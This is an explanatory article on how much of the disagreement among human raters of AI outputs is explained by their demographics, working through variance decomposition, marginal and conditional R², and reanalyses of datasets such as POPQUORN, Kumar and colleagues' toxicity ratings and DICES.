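# How Much of the Disagreement Between Human Raters Do Demographics Explain?

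## What it means for demographics to explain disagreement

Companies that build AI language models pay large numbers of people to judge what the models write. These people, called raters (or "annotators" in many papers), judge items such as social-media comments, conversations with a chatbot or pairs of answers to one question. They might score an item for helpfulness or label it safe or unsafe. Raters who see the same item often disagree. Some datasets also contain each rater's demographics, meaning social characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity, education and country, so researchers can check how strongly the disagreement is related to these characteristics. Their findings depend heavily on what they mean by "explain", because a characteristic can account for a tiny share of the differences between individual ratings even when the groups it separates differ on average.

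### What happens to the judgments

Raters' verdicts are, first of all, training material. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert describes it in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A rater compares two answers, often on a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some developers, Lambert notes, then throw away the degree of preference and keep only which answer won. From many such choices they fit a reward model, a second model that scores any answer and stands in for the raters while the main model trains. The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers answer i to answer j depends only on their scores, r_i and r_j:

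P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

A gap of 1 between the scores corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is chosen. The formula has no term for the person choosing. If answer i wins 73% of its comparisons with j, every rater may lean mildly toward i, or 73% of raters may always pick it and the rest never do. The fitted scores are the same in both cases. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises RLHF-style methods for assuming a single reward function for everybody, which cannot always represent preferences that vary between annotators.

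Developers also use raters to test finished models. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, describes both uses. The company trained its reward model only on human preference data, then had raters compare the finished model with competitors on 1,276 tasks. The raters preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of comparisons, preferred Sonnet in 45%, and called the rest ties. Microsoft AI describes these raters as native English speakers from a range of generalist and professional backgrounds. The margin is only four points, so a different pool of raters might have given a different result.

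If the recorded demographics explain most of the disagreement between raters, a company could recruit a pool that matches the population on age, gender and ethnicity and be fairly confident that it also had the population's range of opinion. A matched pool can still lean one way if demographics explain little. For instance, crowdworkers of every age and ethnicity might be more tolerant of rude language than their neighbours, and demographic balancing would not correct for that. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, warn that indiscriminate pooling presents "hidden annotator contexts" as universal.

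### Four parts of a rating

Suppose many raters score many items. Apart from the overall average, each score is a sum:

rating = item effect + strictness + rater-by-item difference + noise

The item effect is the part of a score that raters share. For example, nearly everyone gives a threat of violence a worse score than a recipe. Strictness is a rater's tendency to score higher or lower than others on every item. A rater-by-item difference is a stable difference from other raters that depends on the item and remains after accounting for strictness. For example, a rater may consistently forgive swearing more than most people do but be harder on jokes about religion. Noise is the part of the score that would change if the same person judged the same item again, because of a slip, tiredness or real indecision.

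Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinctions in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. They illustrate them with two imaginary annotators who each label remarks twice as offensive or not offensive. For "You're being ridiculous", one annotator answers "offensive" both times and the other "not offensive" both times, which is a stable difference in interpretation. For "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard", one of them changes her answer between the two trials. The annotators disagree on the first trial in both cases, so that trial alone can't show which disagreement is stable.

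Most datasets contain one rating per rater per item, which makes it impossible to separate a rater-by-item difference from noise. Researchers in educational testing met the same problem long ago. Generalisability theory, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) summarises, replaces the single error term of older test theory with one for each source of variation, but its notation still combines the rater-by-item interaction and error in one term. The same framework gives some reason to expect that rater-by-item differences matter. In performance tests, a person's score depends heavily on which tasks they get, so examiners need many tasks for a dependable score. A rater's apparent severity may depend on the selection of items in a similar way, but only rating data can show whether it does.

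A stable difference also need not be a difference in values. In one example from Chew and colleagues, an annotator with medical knowledge correctly labels a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures on both occasions, while another gets it wrong both times. Both annotators are consistent, so the decomposition classes their disagreement as one that would recur, but it doesn't determine who is right.

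### What to divide by

If the four parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings, and each part has a share of that total. In an invented but plausible example, the shares are 0.40 for items, 0.10 for strictness, 0.20 for rater-by-item differences and 0.30 for noise. If demographics account for 0.02 of the total, how much have they explained?

| Compared with | Variance | Share from demographics |
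|---|---|---|
| All variance in the ratings | 1.00 | 2% |
| Disagreement (everything except the item effect) | 0.60 | 3.3% |
| Stable disagreement (strictness and rater-by-item differences) | 0.30 | 6.7% |

All three figures are correct. The first includes differences between items in its denominator, although these are not part of the disagreement between raters. Adding many obviously harmless comments to the dataset would therefore lower the 2% without changing anybody's opinion. The last figure excludes noise, which no fact about a rater can predict, so it is the fairest measure of how much demographics reveal out of everything that could be known about the raters. It is also the hardest to obtain, because someone has to estimate the noise. If the whole 0.02 lay in strictness, it would also be correct to report that demographics explain 20% of the variance in strictness.

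The share of variance attributed to demographic groups can depend on which items researchers pick. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a study of AI agents rather than human raters, tested whether the agents score people's profiles differently when the names suggest a different race or gender. These groups accounted for at most 0.74% of the total variance. The paper originally led with that figure but no longer does, because differences between the profiles made up 77 to 100% of the variance, which reflected how the researchers had picked the profiles. The standard deviation of the group effect was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise between repeated calls to the same model. That ratio is still small, but it is much easier to interpret.

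### Marginal and conditional R²

Most of this literature uses R², the proportion of variance in an outcome that the explanatory variables account for. *Extension of Nakagawa & Schielzeth's R2GLMM to random slopes models* (Johnson, 2014) gives an equivalent definition, the proportional reduction in unexplained variance. R² therefore measures how much the variables improve predictions of the outcome.

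Rating data usually call for a mixed model, which has two kinds of effect. Fixed effects are coefficients for covariates, meaning any recorded characteristics that help explain or predict ratings: raters over 60 score 0.2 points lower, for example. Random effects are individual deviations, one for each item or each rater, with a variance that the model estimates. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, define two versions of R² for such models:

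marginal R² = fixed / (fixed + random + residual)

conditional R² = (fixed + random) / (fixed + random + residual)

Marginal R² is the right measure of how much demographics explain, provided they are the only fixed effects. Conditional R² is easy to misread because it also depends on which random effects the researcher included. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) gave every text its own random intercept (a shift up or down that all of its raters share) and entered the raters' characteristics as fixed effects. The difference between conditional and marginal R² in their regressions is therefore the share of variance due to differences between texts. A high conditional R² there means that some texts are far more toxic or polite than others, and is not evidence that the regression explains the differences between raters.

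If the invented demographic share of 0.02 is part of the strictness share, conditional R² is 0.42 for a model with an effect for each item, 0.10 for a model with an effect for each rater instead, and 0.50 for a model with both. Marginal R² is 0.02 in all three models.

### Differences that cancel out

An ordinary demographic coefficient shifts all of a group's ratings by the same amount, so it can only capture differences in strictness. But groups may also differ only on particular items. For example, 70% of group A and 30% of group B might accept a comment mocking a religion, while 30% of group A and 70% of group B accept a comment mocking the religion's critics. Both groups accept half of the comments on average, so the average difference between them and the marginal R² of group membership are both zero. Yet group membership explains 16% of the variance in these votes if its effect is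 allowed to differ between the comments.

Averaging each rater's scores over many items has the same drawback. With the shares above and 100 items per rater, the rater-by-item part of a rater's average shrinks from 0.20 to 0.002 and the noise from 0.30 to 0.003, while strictness stays at 0.10. Strictness then accounts for about 95% of the variance in the averages, so a researcher who correlates them with age or ethnicity is testing almost only for demographic differences in strictness.

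The remedy is to let the effect of a group vary from item to item, which is called a random slope. The original R² formula for generalised mixed models did not cover random slopes, but Johnson extended it to include them. Even in the extended formula, the variance from the slopes counts as random-effect variance, so marginal R² excludes it. Marginal R² can therefore be low even when demographic groups disagree strongly about a minority of items.

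There is some evidence that such items exist. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) sorted raters in several safety datasets into four cultural quadrants, by whether their countries lean traditional or secular and whether those countries put survival or self-expression first. In most of the datasets, roughly 10% of items were ones that exactly one quadrant would probably judge unsafe. One was a comment asking how many more decades the Catholic Church would need to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries called it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

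The 10% figure is uncertain. A quadrant needs only three votes on an item to count, and by the paper's formula a split of three out of three against one out of three is enough to flag the item, which will sometimes happen by chance. Under a stricter threshold, the rate falls to about 3%. Still, the comparison examines items individually, unlike a regression with a single coefficient per group.

### A gap between groups and a guess about one person

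Suppose two groups of equal size vote on whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable, and 55% of the first group and 45% of the second approve. Overall approval is 50%, so the variance of a single yes-or-no vote is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's rate is 0.05 from the overall rate, so the variance between the groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. Group membership therefore explains 1% of the variance in individual votes. Knowing a person's group barely helps in guessing their vote, since it raises the chance of being right from 50% to 55%.

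If a survey asks 1,000 people in each group, the standard error of the gap (its typical sampling error) is about 2.2 percentage points. The observed gap of 10 points is then about 4.5 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce. With 50 people per group, the same gap would be only one standard error and could easily be due to chance. Group membership would explain 1% of the variation in votes in both cases.

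The gap is large enough to matter, because a majority of one group accepts the answer and a majority of the other rejects it. A panel with 60% of its members from the first group would on average approve at 51%, and a panel with 60% from the second at 49%, so recruitment could change the result of a majority vote. The group also explains much more of the variance in averages over many people than in single votes. If half of a set of 1,000-person panels were drawn entirely from one group and half entirely from the other, the group would account for about 91% of the variance in the panels' approval rates, because individual differences mostly cancel within a panel.

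A significance test, a comparison of group averages and a prediction about one person serve different purposes. The test is used to judge whether chance could have produced the pattern, and with enough raters it will detect very small effects. Group averages are useful for finding out whether a product treats a population badly. Individual prediction matters for personalisation and for any scheme that uses a demographic profile in place of a person.

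In real datasets, statistical significance can be a poor guide to how much demographics explain. Saakyan and colleagues fitted a model with a rater effect, an item effect and a residual to each of eight safety datasets, then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The addition significantly improved the fit in six of the eight. It reduced the variance between raters, which reflects differences in strictness, by about 5% on average. In the largest dataset, with about 4,300 raters, the improvement was highly significant but the reduction was only 0.8%. In another, with about 500 raters, the reduction was 10.5% but the improvement was not significant, and some of that reduction may be due to overfitting.

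### What nobody wrote down

If demographics leave most of the disagreement unexplained, the rest could be a mix of noise and unobserved heterogeneity, which means stable differences between people that no recorded covariate captures. Two women of the same age, city and education may disagree about a joke because one of them grew up with a bully, and they would disagree about it again tomorrow. Hu and Collier suggest that personality, moral and political beliefs, and lived experience may account for the variance their regressions left unexplained. Their conjecture is reasonable, but the residual can't confirm it, because it would look much the same if the raters had been careless.

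One way to study unobserved heterogeneity is to look for latent types, which are groups of people who judge alike but whom no one has labelled as a group. Researchers infer these types from the ratings. For example, some raters might object to profanity wherever it occurs, while others mind only insults aimed at a person. These two types might contain the same mix of ages and ethnicities, or one might be mostly old and the other mostly young. Testing types and demographics on the ratings used to form the types favours the types, because a statistician can always find clusters that fit the data at hand. A fair comparison uses ratings that played no part in forming the types.

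Researchers have studied the question in several ways. The simplest is to run a regression on an existing annotation dataset. In other studies, a balanced panel judges the same chatbot conversations, as in DICES, or participants rate their own live conversations, as in PRISM and HUMAINE. Researchers also use opinion surveys to compare a language model's answers with those of population groups, and some studies measure values and attitudes directly instead of inferring them from a profile. Others test how well a model can predict a rater's answers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), for example, compares predictions based on demographics, a few past ratings, or a written description of the rater's values with predictions made without any information about the rater. The stricter tests use held-out raters, people whose ratings were all excluded from the model's training.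 Economists have spent decades separating observed from unobserved differences in the choices people make, and their methods apply here too. Some studies have the same people judge the same items twice, which is the most direct way to find out how much of the unexplained disagreement is noise.

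## Regressions on existing annotation datasets

Hu and Collier collected ten rating tasks from public datasets that record something about each rater, and fitted the same regression to all of them. In these tasks people judge, for example, how toxic a comment is, whether a reply is ironic or whether an action is socially acceptable. For rater j and text i, the model is

rating_ij = constant + β · (characteristics of rater j) + u_i + e_ij

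where u_i is the text's random intercept and e_ij is everything else. There is no rater effect, so e_ij contains noise, rater-by-item differences and any strictness that the recorded characteristics don't predict.

Two of the datasets come up repeatedly below. Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced POPQUORN in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* They recruited Americans to match the population on sex, age and race, and had them rate Reddit comments for offensiveness and work emails for politeness. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 Americans to rate the toxicity of social-media comments and answer questions about their demographics, attitudes and online habits.

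| Judgment (dataset) | Recorded characteristics | Ratings per text | Conditional R² | Marginal R² | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Kumar and colleagues) | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 5.1 | 0.349 | 0.106 | 14% |
| Social acceptability (Social-Chem-101) | Demographics | 6.1 | 0.432 | 0.097 | 15% |
| Irony (EPIC) | Demographics | 4.7 | 0.289 | 0.091 | 11% |
| Toxicity (annWithAttitudes) | Demographics, attitudes | 5.5 | 0.611 | 0.045 | 10% |
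| Sentiment of tweets | Demographics, attitudes | 4.2 | 0.329 | 0.036 | 5% |
| Social bias (SBIC) | Demographics | 3.2 | 0.758 | 0.031 | 11% |
| Offensiveness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 8.7 | 0.319 | 0.029 | 4% |
| Toxicity (NLPositionality) | Demographics | 29.6 | 0.432 | 0.017 | 3% |
| Politeness (POPQUORN) | Demographics | 6.7 | 0.454 | 0.014 | 3% |
| Social acceptability (NLPositionality) | Demographics | 50.2 | 0.513 | 0.005 | 1% |

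Hu and Collier write that the raters' recorded characteristics explain 1.4% to 10.6% of the variance, but the lowest value in their table is 0.5%. Roughly 25% to 70% of the variance is explained by neither the texts nor these characteristics.

The last column is calculated from their two R² values, by dividing marginal R² by the variance that remains after subtracting the text effect. This remaining variance is roughly the disagreement between raters. The median rises from about 3% to about 8%, and the ranking of some tasks changes. In the social-bias data, texts account for 73% of the variance, so a marginal R² of 0.031 is about 11% of the remaining 27%. On either measure, the recorded characteristics leave at least 85% of the disagreement unexplained in every task. Such low figures aren't inherent to the method, since a similar regression explains 72% of the variance in Americans' reported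 presidential votes.

The rows are hard to compare. The top figure includes the effects of attitudes and online behaviour, so it is not a purely demographic share. The two social-acceptability datasets record only demographics, yet their marginal R² values differ by a factor of about twenty. Paid crowdworkers rated one and volunteers from 87 countries rated the other, and the texts and background questions were also different. Hu and Collier list the number of ratings per text but not the number of raters, although the number of raters turns out to be important.

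### Toxicity ratings from 17,280 people

Kumar and colleagues recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan on a five-point scale, and five people rated each comment. The researchers chose comments using automatic toxicity scores from Google Jigsaw's Perspective API, taking more from the score ranges where people had disagreed most in a pilot. Only 15% of the comments received five identical ratings. A random sample would have contained far more harmless comments, and demographics would probably have explained a smaller share of the total variance.

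Kumar and colleagues' own regression estimates the odds that a person calls a random comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other recorded traits constant. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant. They were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ raters as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had themselves been targets of toxic content as for those who had not. The odds were also higher for parents (1.33), adults under 35 (about 1.23, compared with those aged 35–44) and members of racial or ethnic minorities (1.13), but lower for people who had seen others targeted (0.78). The regression found no significant difference between men and women, or between conservatives and liberals.

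These differences are probably real, because the regression uses each person's count of toxic verdicts and allows for extra variation between people, so it doesn't treat 20 ratings from one person as if they came from 20 people. But the differences could still explain only a small share of the variance. If raters who are not LGBTQ+ flag 30% of comments, an odds ratio of 1.64 implies that LGBTQ+ raters flag about 41%, which is a large gap for anyone setting a moderation policy. Because only 16% of the raters were LGBTQ+, that gap would explain 0.8% of the variance in single verdicts.

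It is less clear which characteristics matter most. When Hu and Collier removed one characteristic at a time from their regression on these data, R² fell most for race (0.024), followed by LGBTQ+ status (0.019), political affiliation (0.018), religion (0.013), and age and gender (about 0.004 each). But race and politics had only weak effects in Kumar and colleagues' regression. The two analyses group the answers differently, and the fall in R² depends on how common a trait is as well as how strongly it is related to the ratings.

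The smaller sample may be another reason. Hu and Collier appear to have done this analysis on the 600 instances they drew from each dataset to test persona prompting (telling a language model who the rater is and asking it to answer as that person). On that sample, marginal R² for the Kumar data was 0.20, almost twice the 0.106 for the full dataset. Overfitting may explain part of the difference. A regression with p coefficients fitted to n independent ratings of pure noise has an expected R² of about p/n, which is 7% for 40 coefficients and 600 ratings. If the 600 instances are comments with five ratings each, it is closer to 1%. Chance differences between the samples presumably account for some of the rest. Moving from the full datasets to the smaller samples also raised marginal R² from 0.014 to 0.03 for the politeness data, but lowered it from 0.045 to 0.03 for annWithAttitudes. Any single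 value in the table could easily be off by a factor of two.

Kumar and colleagues also looked for the Perspective score above which each person, and each demographic group, would want comments hidden. Compared with a single threshold for everybody, individual thresholds raised average accuracy by 86%, from 0.37 to 0.68, while group thresholds raised it by at most 21%. This comparison favours individuals too much. Kumar and colleagues fitted each personal threshold to just 20 ratings and don't mention testing it on other ratings from the same person. They also gave the highest possible threshold to anyone who wanted nothing hidden, which makes the classifier right about that person almost automatically. Individual differences may well be larger than group differences here, but the 86% gain is poor evidence of how much larger.

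### POPQUORN and the missing rater effect

POPQUORN also shows clear group differences that seem to explain little of the variation in ratings. In its offensiveness task, 262 people each rated about 50 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, giving 13,036 ratings. Pei and Jurgens fitted a regression with a random effect for each comment. Compared with Asian raters, Black raters scored comments 0.18 points higher, White raters 0.10 lower and Hispanic raters 0.41 lower. Raters aged 60–64 scored 0.31 points higher than the youngest group, and those in their late twenties and thirties scored 0.14 to 0.19 lower. All of these differences were statistically significant, most of them at p < 0.001, but women and men did not differ significantly. Hu and Collier report a marginal R² of only 0.029.

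The significance tests, however, depended on leaving out the rater effect. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, refitted the regression with and without a random intercept for each rater. Adding the intercept barely changed the coefficients, but it made their standard errors about 3.5 times larger, and no demographic effect remained significant. For example, the difference between Black and Asian raters stayed at about 0.19, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160 and its p-value from 0.00004 to 0.24. Without the intercept, the regression counts 50 ratings from one strict person as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group. Hu and Collier also tried adding a rater effect, but dropped it because the coefficients were very similar. Leaving it out is reasonable for estimating the coefficients, but not for judging how certain they are.

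So POPQUORN doesn't establish whether these groups differ. The 95% interval for the Hispanic coefficient now runs from about −0.94 to +0.15. Probably only a few of the raters were Hispanic, and collecting more ratings from the same people would hardly narrow the interval.

Pei and Jurgens also report that White raters' average scores correlated at 0.66 with scores from an earlier study of the same comments, against about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. They suggest that the earlier raters were mostly White. But the gap could also come from the number of raters in each group. In a sample that matches the US population, a comment might have six White raters and one Black rater, and an average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. Agreement in these data is low (Krippendorff's α of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the correlation for a single rating would be about 0.42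 even if Black and White raters judged in exactly the same way.

### Comparing demographics with all of strictness

The growth of the standard errors makes it possible to estimate how much of POPQUORN's disagreement is strictness. When every rater gives m ratings, ignoring the rater effect understates the squared standard error of a rater characteristic by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is strictness as a share of the variance left over after the comment effect and the demographics. Here m is about 50 and the factor is about 3.56² ≈ 12.7, so ρ is about 0.24. By this rough calculation, strictness that demographics don't predict accounts for 16% of the total variance, compared with the 2.9% that demographics do predict. Demographics would therefore explain about 15% of all strictness.

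Even that share is too high, because the regression has 16 demographic coefficients and only about 250 raters. It would explain 6 or 7% of the variation in strictness even if demographics were irrelevant. Correcting for this lowers the share to about 9%, which is fairly close to Saakyan and colleagues' average of about 5%. The same correction lowers POPQUORN's marginal R² of 0.029 by roughly 0.01. Other datasets with few raters probably need a similar correction, however many ratings they contain.

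Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, included a rater effect when they analysed judgments of whether English and Spanish tweets were sexist. They mistakenly report that demographics account for 8% of the variance. Their logistic model gives a variance of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for raters and 0.30 for language. A logistic model also has a residual variance fixed at π²/3 ≈ 3.29 whatever the data, which brings the total to 42.85. The 8% is this residual divided by the total, so it includes no demographic effect.

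The useful number in that analysis is the raters' share of the variance, 5.54 / 42.85 or about 13%, which reflects differences in strictness that remain after accounting for demographics. Even this is uncertain, because Mohammadi and colleagues weighted the ratings to balance groups and labels, which may have distorted the variances. They don't report the variance due to the demographic coefficients, so we can't tell from their results what share of the differences in strictness demographics explain.

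They did see the same loss of significance as in POPQUORN. In a simple regression that treated all labels as independent, every demographic coefficient was highly significant. Most lost significance in the mixed model, although Latino raters, raters with only a high-school education and raters living in Africa were still significantly less likely to call a tweet sexist. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) also used a random intercept for each rater and found a significant gender effect, but it was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests.

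Simpler tests on newer data also point to small shares. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) covers about 3,000 labelling assignments on posts about US elections. The labels' associations with raters' demographics or politics mostly have a Cramér's V between 0.07 and 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no label, V squared is the share of variance that group membership explains, so these values correspond to about 0.5% to 3%. The tests treat assignments as independent, so they may overstate statistical significance here too.

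### What an additive model can miss

Hu and Collier add up a separate effect for each characteristic in all their regressions. They call this a weak baseline because it omits interactions and assumes linear relationships. It also treats the steps of a rating scale as equally large, although the gap between "not toxic" and "slightly toxic" may matter more to people than the gap between "very" and "extremely" toxic. Assuming equal steps probably does little harm. Maurer and colleagues fitted POPQUORN once with equal steps and once with a model for ordered categories, and the two sets of estimates correlated at more than 0.91.

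Interactions between characteristics are a more serious omission. In Mohammadi and colleagues' regression, the odds of a "sexist" label are 5.5 times as high for Black raters as for White ones, and 0.06 times as high for raters in Africa as for those in Europe. The model multiplies the two, so the odds for a Black rater in Africa are 0.31 times those for a White rater in Europe. This additive model assumes that being Black makes the same difference in Africa as in Europe. Maurer and colleagues found a clearer interaction in a hate-speech dataset, where neither age nor ideology had a detectable effect by itself. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals.

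The effect of a rater's characteristics can also depend on the text. Maurer and colleagues tested this by adding measures of each text's language, such as the number of hateful words. In POPQUORN, no rater characteristic had a detectable effect across all comments, but hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's. Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects strongly towards zero, so it may miss weak effects. When they split the roughly 4,300 raters of D3CODE, an international dataset, into two random halves that had rated the same texts, only about half of the detected effects appeared in both.

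Averages may hide gender differences on particular texts. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, tested whether splitting raters by a characteristic reduces the polarisation of their ratings more than splitting them at random. They found that gender and race helped to explain polarisation consistently across four datasets. One of these was Kumar and colleagues' comments, where men and women had equal odds of calling a random comment toxic. Both results can be correct if women are harsher on some comments and men on others.

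*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available bound on how much more demographics would explain if a regression let group differences vary by item. It splits the variation among the labels on each item into differences between groups and differences within them, and corrects for the spurious differences that small groups produce. Because the split is within items, it should also count group differences that change direction from one item to the next. No single characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Pairs of raters agreed on 63 to 71% of labels overall, and belonging to the same group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points. No single characteristic therefore seems to have a large effect, even when that effect can vary by item,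 though combinations of characteristics could explain more.

Most of these datasets have too few raters per text to settle that question. Eight of the ten tasks in Hu and Collier's table have fewer than nine ratings per text, so a group such as older Black women will usually contribute one rating to a text or none. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tried every possible group of three or more raters for each comment in two of the datasets with about five ratings per comment, and for some comments no grouping removed the polarisation. This can happen simply because there are so few ratings. If five people give ratings of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, any three of them will still be split. They estimate that reliably attributing polarisation to groups takes up to about 20 raters per comment.

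## Balanced panels judging the same chatbot conversations: DICES

A handful of ratings per text is too few to show whether two groups disagree about it. Google researchers built DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) with at least 60 ratings of every conversation. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) draws these conversations from a collection of 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Each conversation has at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply.

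The dataset has two parts. In DICES-350, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. In DICES-990, 173 raters in the United States and India judged 990 conversations, but each rater saw only some of them. For DICES-350, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age bands with four ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine and White).

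The final balance was only approximate. The researchers removed 19 of the 123 raters, 14 of them men, for poor work. This left 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters. One warning sign was disagreeing with other raters unusually often. The researchers then checked each suspicious case by hand, but a screen like this may still remove some sincere people with unusual views.

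The researchers derived each rater's overall verdict on a conversation from the rater's answers to 16 questions about matters such as harmful content, unfair bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made the verdict unsafe. About 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The one-"yes" rule magnifies small differences in strictness and the effect of carelessness. A rater who answered "yes" at random to just 2.5% of the questions would have a third of the conversations counted as unsafe.

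### What full crossing makes possible

Every DICES-350 rater judged the same 350 conversations, so a rater's share of "unsafe" verdicts directly measures their strictness, not the mix of conversations they saw. Each ethnic group supplies 13 to 25 ratings of every conversation, so researchers can look for group differences that vary by conversation, including ones that cancel out on average. They can also use each rater's complete set of verdicts to cluster raters by how they judge or to train models that predict individual raters' verdicts.

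No rater judged the same conversation twice, so researchers can separate a group's reaction to a conversation from noise, but not an individual's. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere disagreement from error.

Having 36,400 ratings doesn't make up for having only 104 raters. On a single conversation, two groups of 24 raters must differ by about 28 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

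### The "lynching tree" conversation

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) begins with a conversation in which a person writes "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to the subject.

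The percentages correspond to 9 of 25 and 16 of 23, or 25 of 48 overall. The variance of a single verdict (unsafe or not) is 0.52 × 0.48 ≈ 0.25, and the variance between the two groups is 0.52 × 0.48 × (0.70 − 0.36)² ≈ 0.028. Ethnicity therefore explains about 11% of the variance among these 48 people, which is a large effect by the standards of this literature. The other 89% is within the groups. If you guessed each person's verdict from their ethnicity, you would be right 67% of the time, against 52% if you always guessed "unsafe".

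Ethnicity explains a smaller share of the variance, about 7%, across the whole panel when we divide it into three groups (White, Black and everyone else). Of the 56 raters who were neither White nor Black, 36 (64%) called the conversation unsafe. That is close to the figure for Black raters, so the White raters stand out. Gender explains about 0.4% of the variance, since 61% of women and 55% of men called the conversation unsafe.

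Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so we can infer little from it about the other 349. Even if White and Black raters judged in exactly the same way, a gap this large between groups of this size would arise by chance in about 2% of conversations, or around seven of the 350. Chance seems a less likely explanation when the subject is lynching, but some of the gap could still come from White raters being more lenient in general. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, mentions an earlier analysis in which demographic groups in DICES differed in where they set the threshold for "unsafe", rather than in which conversations they flagged. That would suggest that most group differences in DICES are differences in strictness, but the paper gives only the analysis's conclusion, so it is weak evidence.

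### Separate and joint effects

Homan and colleagues combined both parts of DICES, which gave them 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters. Google had collected the ratings in three phases, each with a different panel. Phases 1 and 2 together covered 990 conversations, and phase 3 covered the other 350. Homan and colleagues fitted mixed models with a random intercept for each rater and each conversation. In these models, a rater has a continuous sense of how unsafe a conversation is, and answers "safe", "unsure" or "unsafe" depending on where that sense falls relative to two thresholds.

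The null model contains only the random intercepts. The additive model adds ethnicity, gender, age, education and data-collection phase, each with its own separate effect. The intersectional model also lets the effect of ethnicity depend on the other four, so that being a woman can make a different difference for South Asian and White raters. (An intersectional group is one defined by several characteristics at once.)

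| Model | Predictive fit (ELPD) | Conditional R² | Marginal R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | −56,412 | 0.588 | 0 |
| Additive | −47,374 | 0.604 | 0.281 |
| Intersectional | −47,349 | 0.604 | 0.297 |

ELPD estimates how well a model would predict new ratings. It is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to ratings left out of the fit, so a higher value is better.

Homan and colleagues conclude that ethnicity and gender have weak effects on their own but strong effects in combination. They report that South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call conversations unsafe, while East Asian women were less likely.

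The separate effects are stronger than they appear in the intersectional model, where the coefficient for South Asian raters applies only to the reference case of college-educated men in phase 1. The additive model estimates one effect for all South Asian raters. In that model, they scored 1.12 higher than White raters on the underlying scale, while East Asian raters scored 0.64 lower. Both differences are clearly distinguishable from zero and large compared with the remaining standard deviation of strictness, about 0.9. The South Asian difference is harder to interpret because the model has no term for country, and many of these raters presumably lived in India.

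The joint effects are less certain than the summary implies. The additional difference for East Asian women is −0.77, with a 95% credible interval from −1.46 to −0.08. For South Asian women it is +0.45, with an interval from −0.14 to 1.04, which includes zero. The model has 49 such interaction coefficients, and one or two would probably look as extreme as the East Asian one by chance. The comparison with White raters also depends on the phase. Adding up the published coefficients puts East Asian women 0.66 below White men in phase 1 but level with them in phase 3. Homan and colleagues also report a striking effect of education among Indigenous raters, but there were only ten of them.

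Age has a clearer effect, with older raters less likely to call a conversation unsafe. The coefficient table gives −0.43 (−0.60 to −0.26) for age, in a model that codes "safe" as 0 and "unsafe" as 2. A figure caption and the discussion match this, but a sentence in the results contradicts it by saying that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings. The lynching conversation was an exception to the pattern, with 67% of raters from Generation X or older calling it unsafe, compared with 55% of those from Generation Z.

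### Why the marginal R² of 0.28 is not a demographic share

The marginal R² values of 28 to 30% include the effect of the data-collection phase, so they don't measure how much variance demographics alone explain. Phase 3 had a higher proportion of unsafe conversations by design, and Homan and colleagues found that the largest differences in ratings were between phases. The estimated chance of an "unsafe" verdict rose from 7% in phase 1 to 13% in phase 3 for White raters, and from 11% to 63% for South Asian raters.

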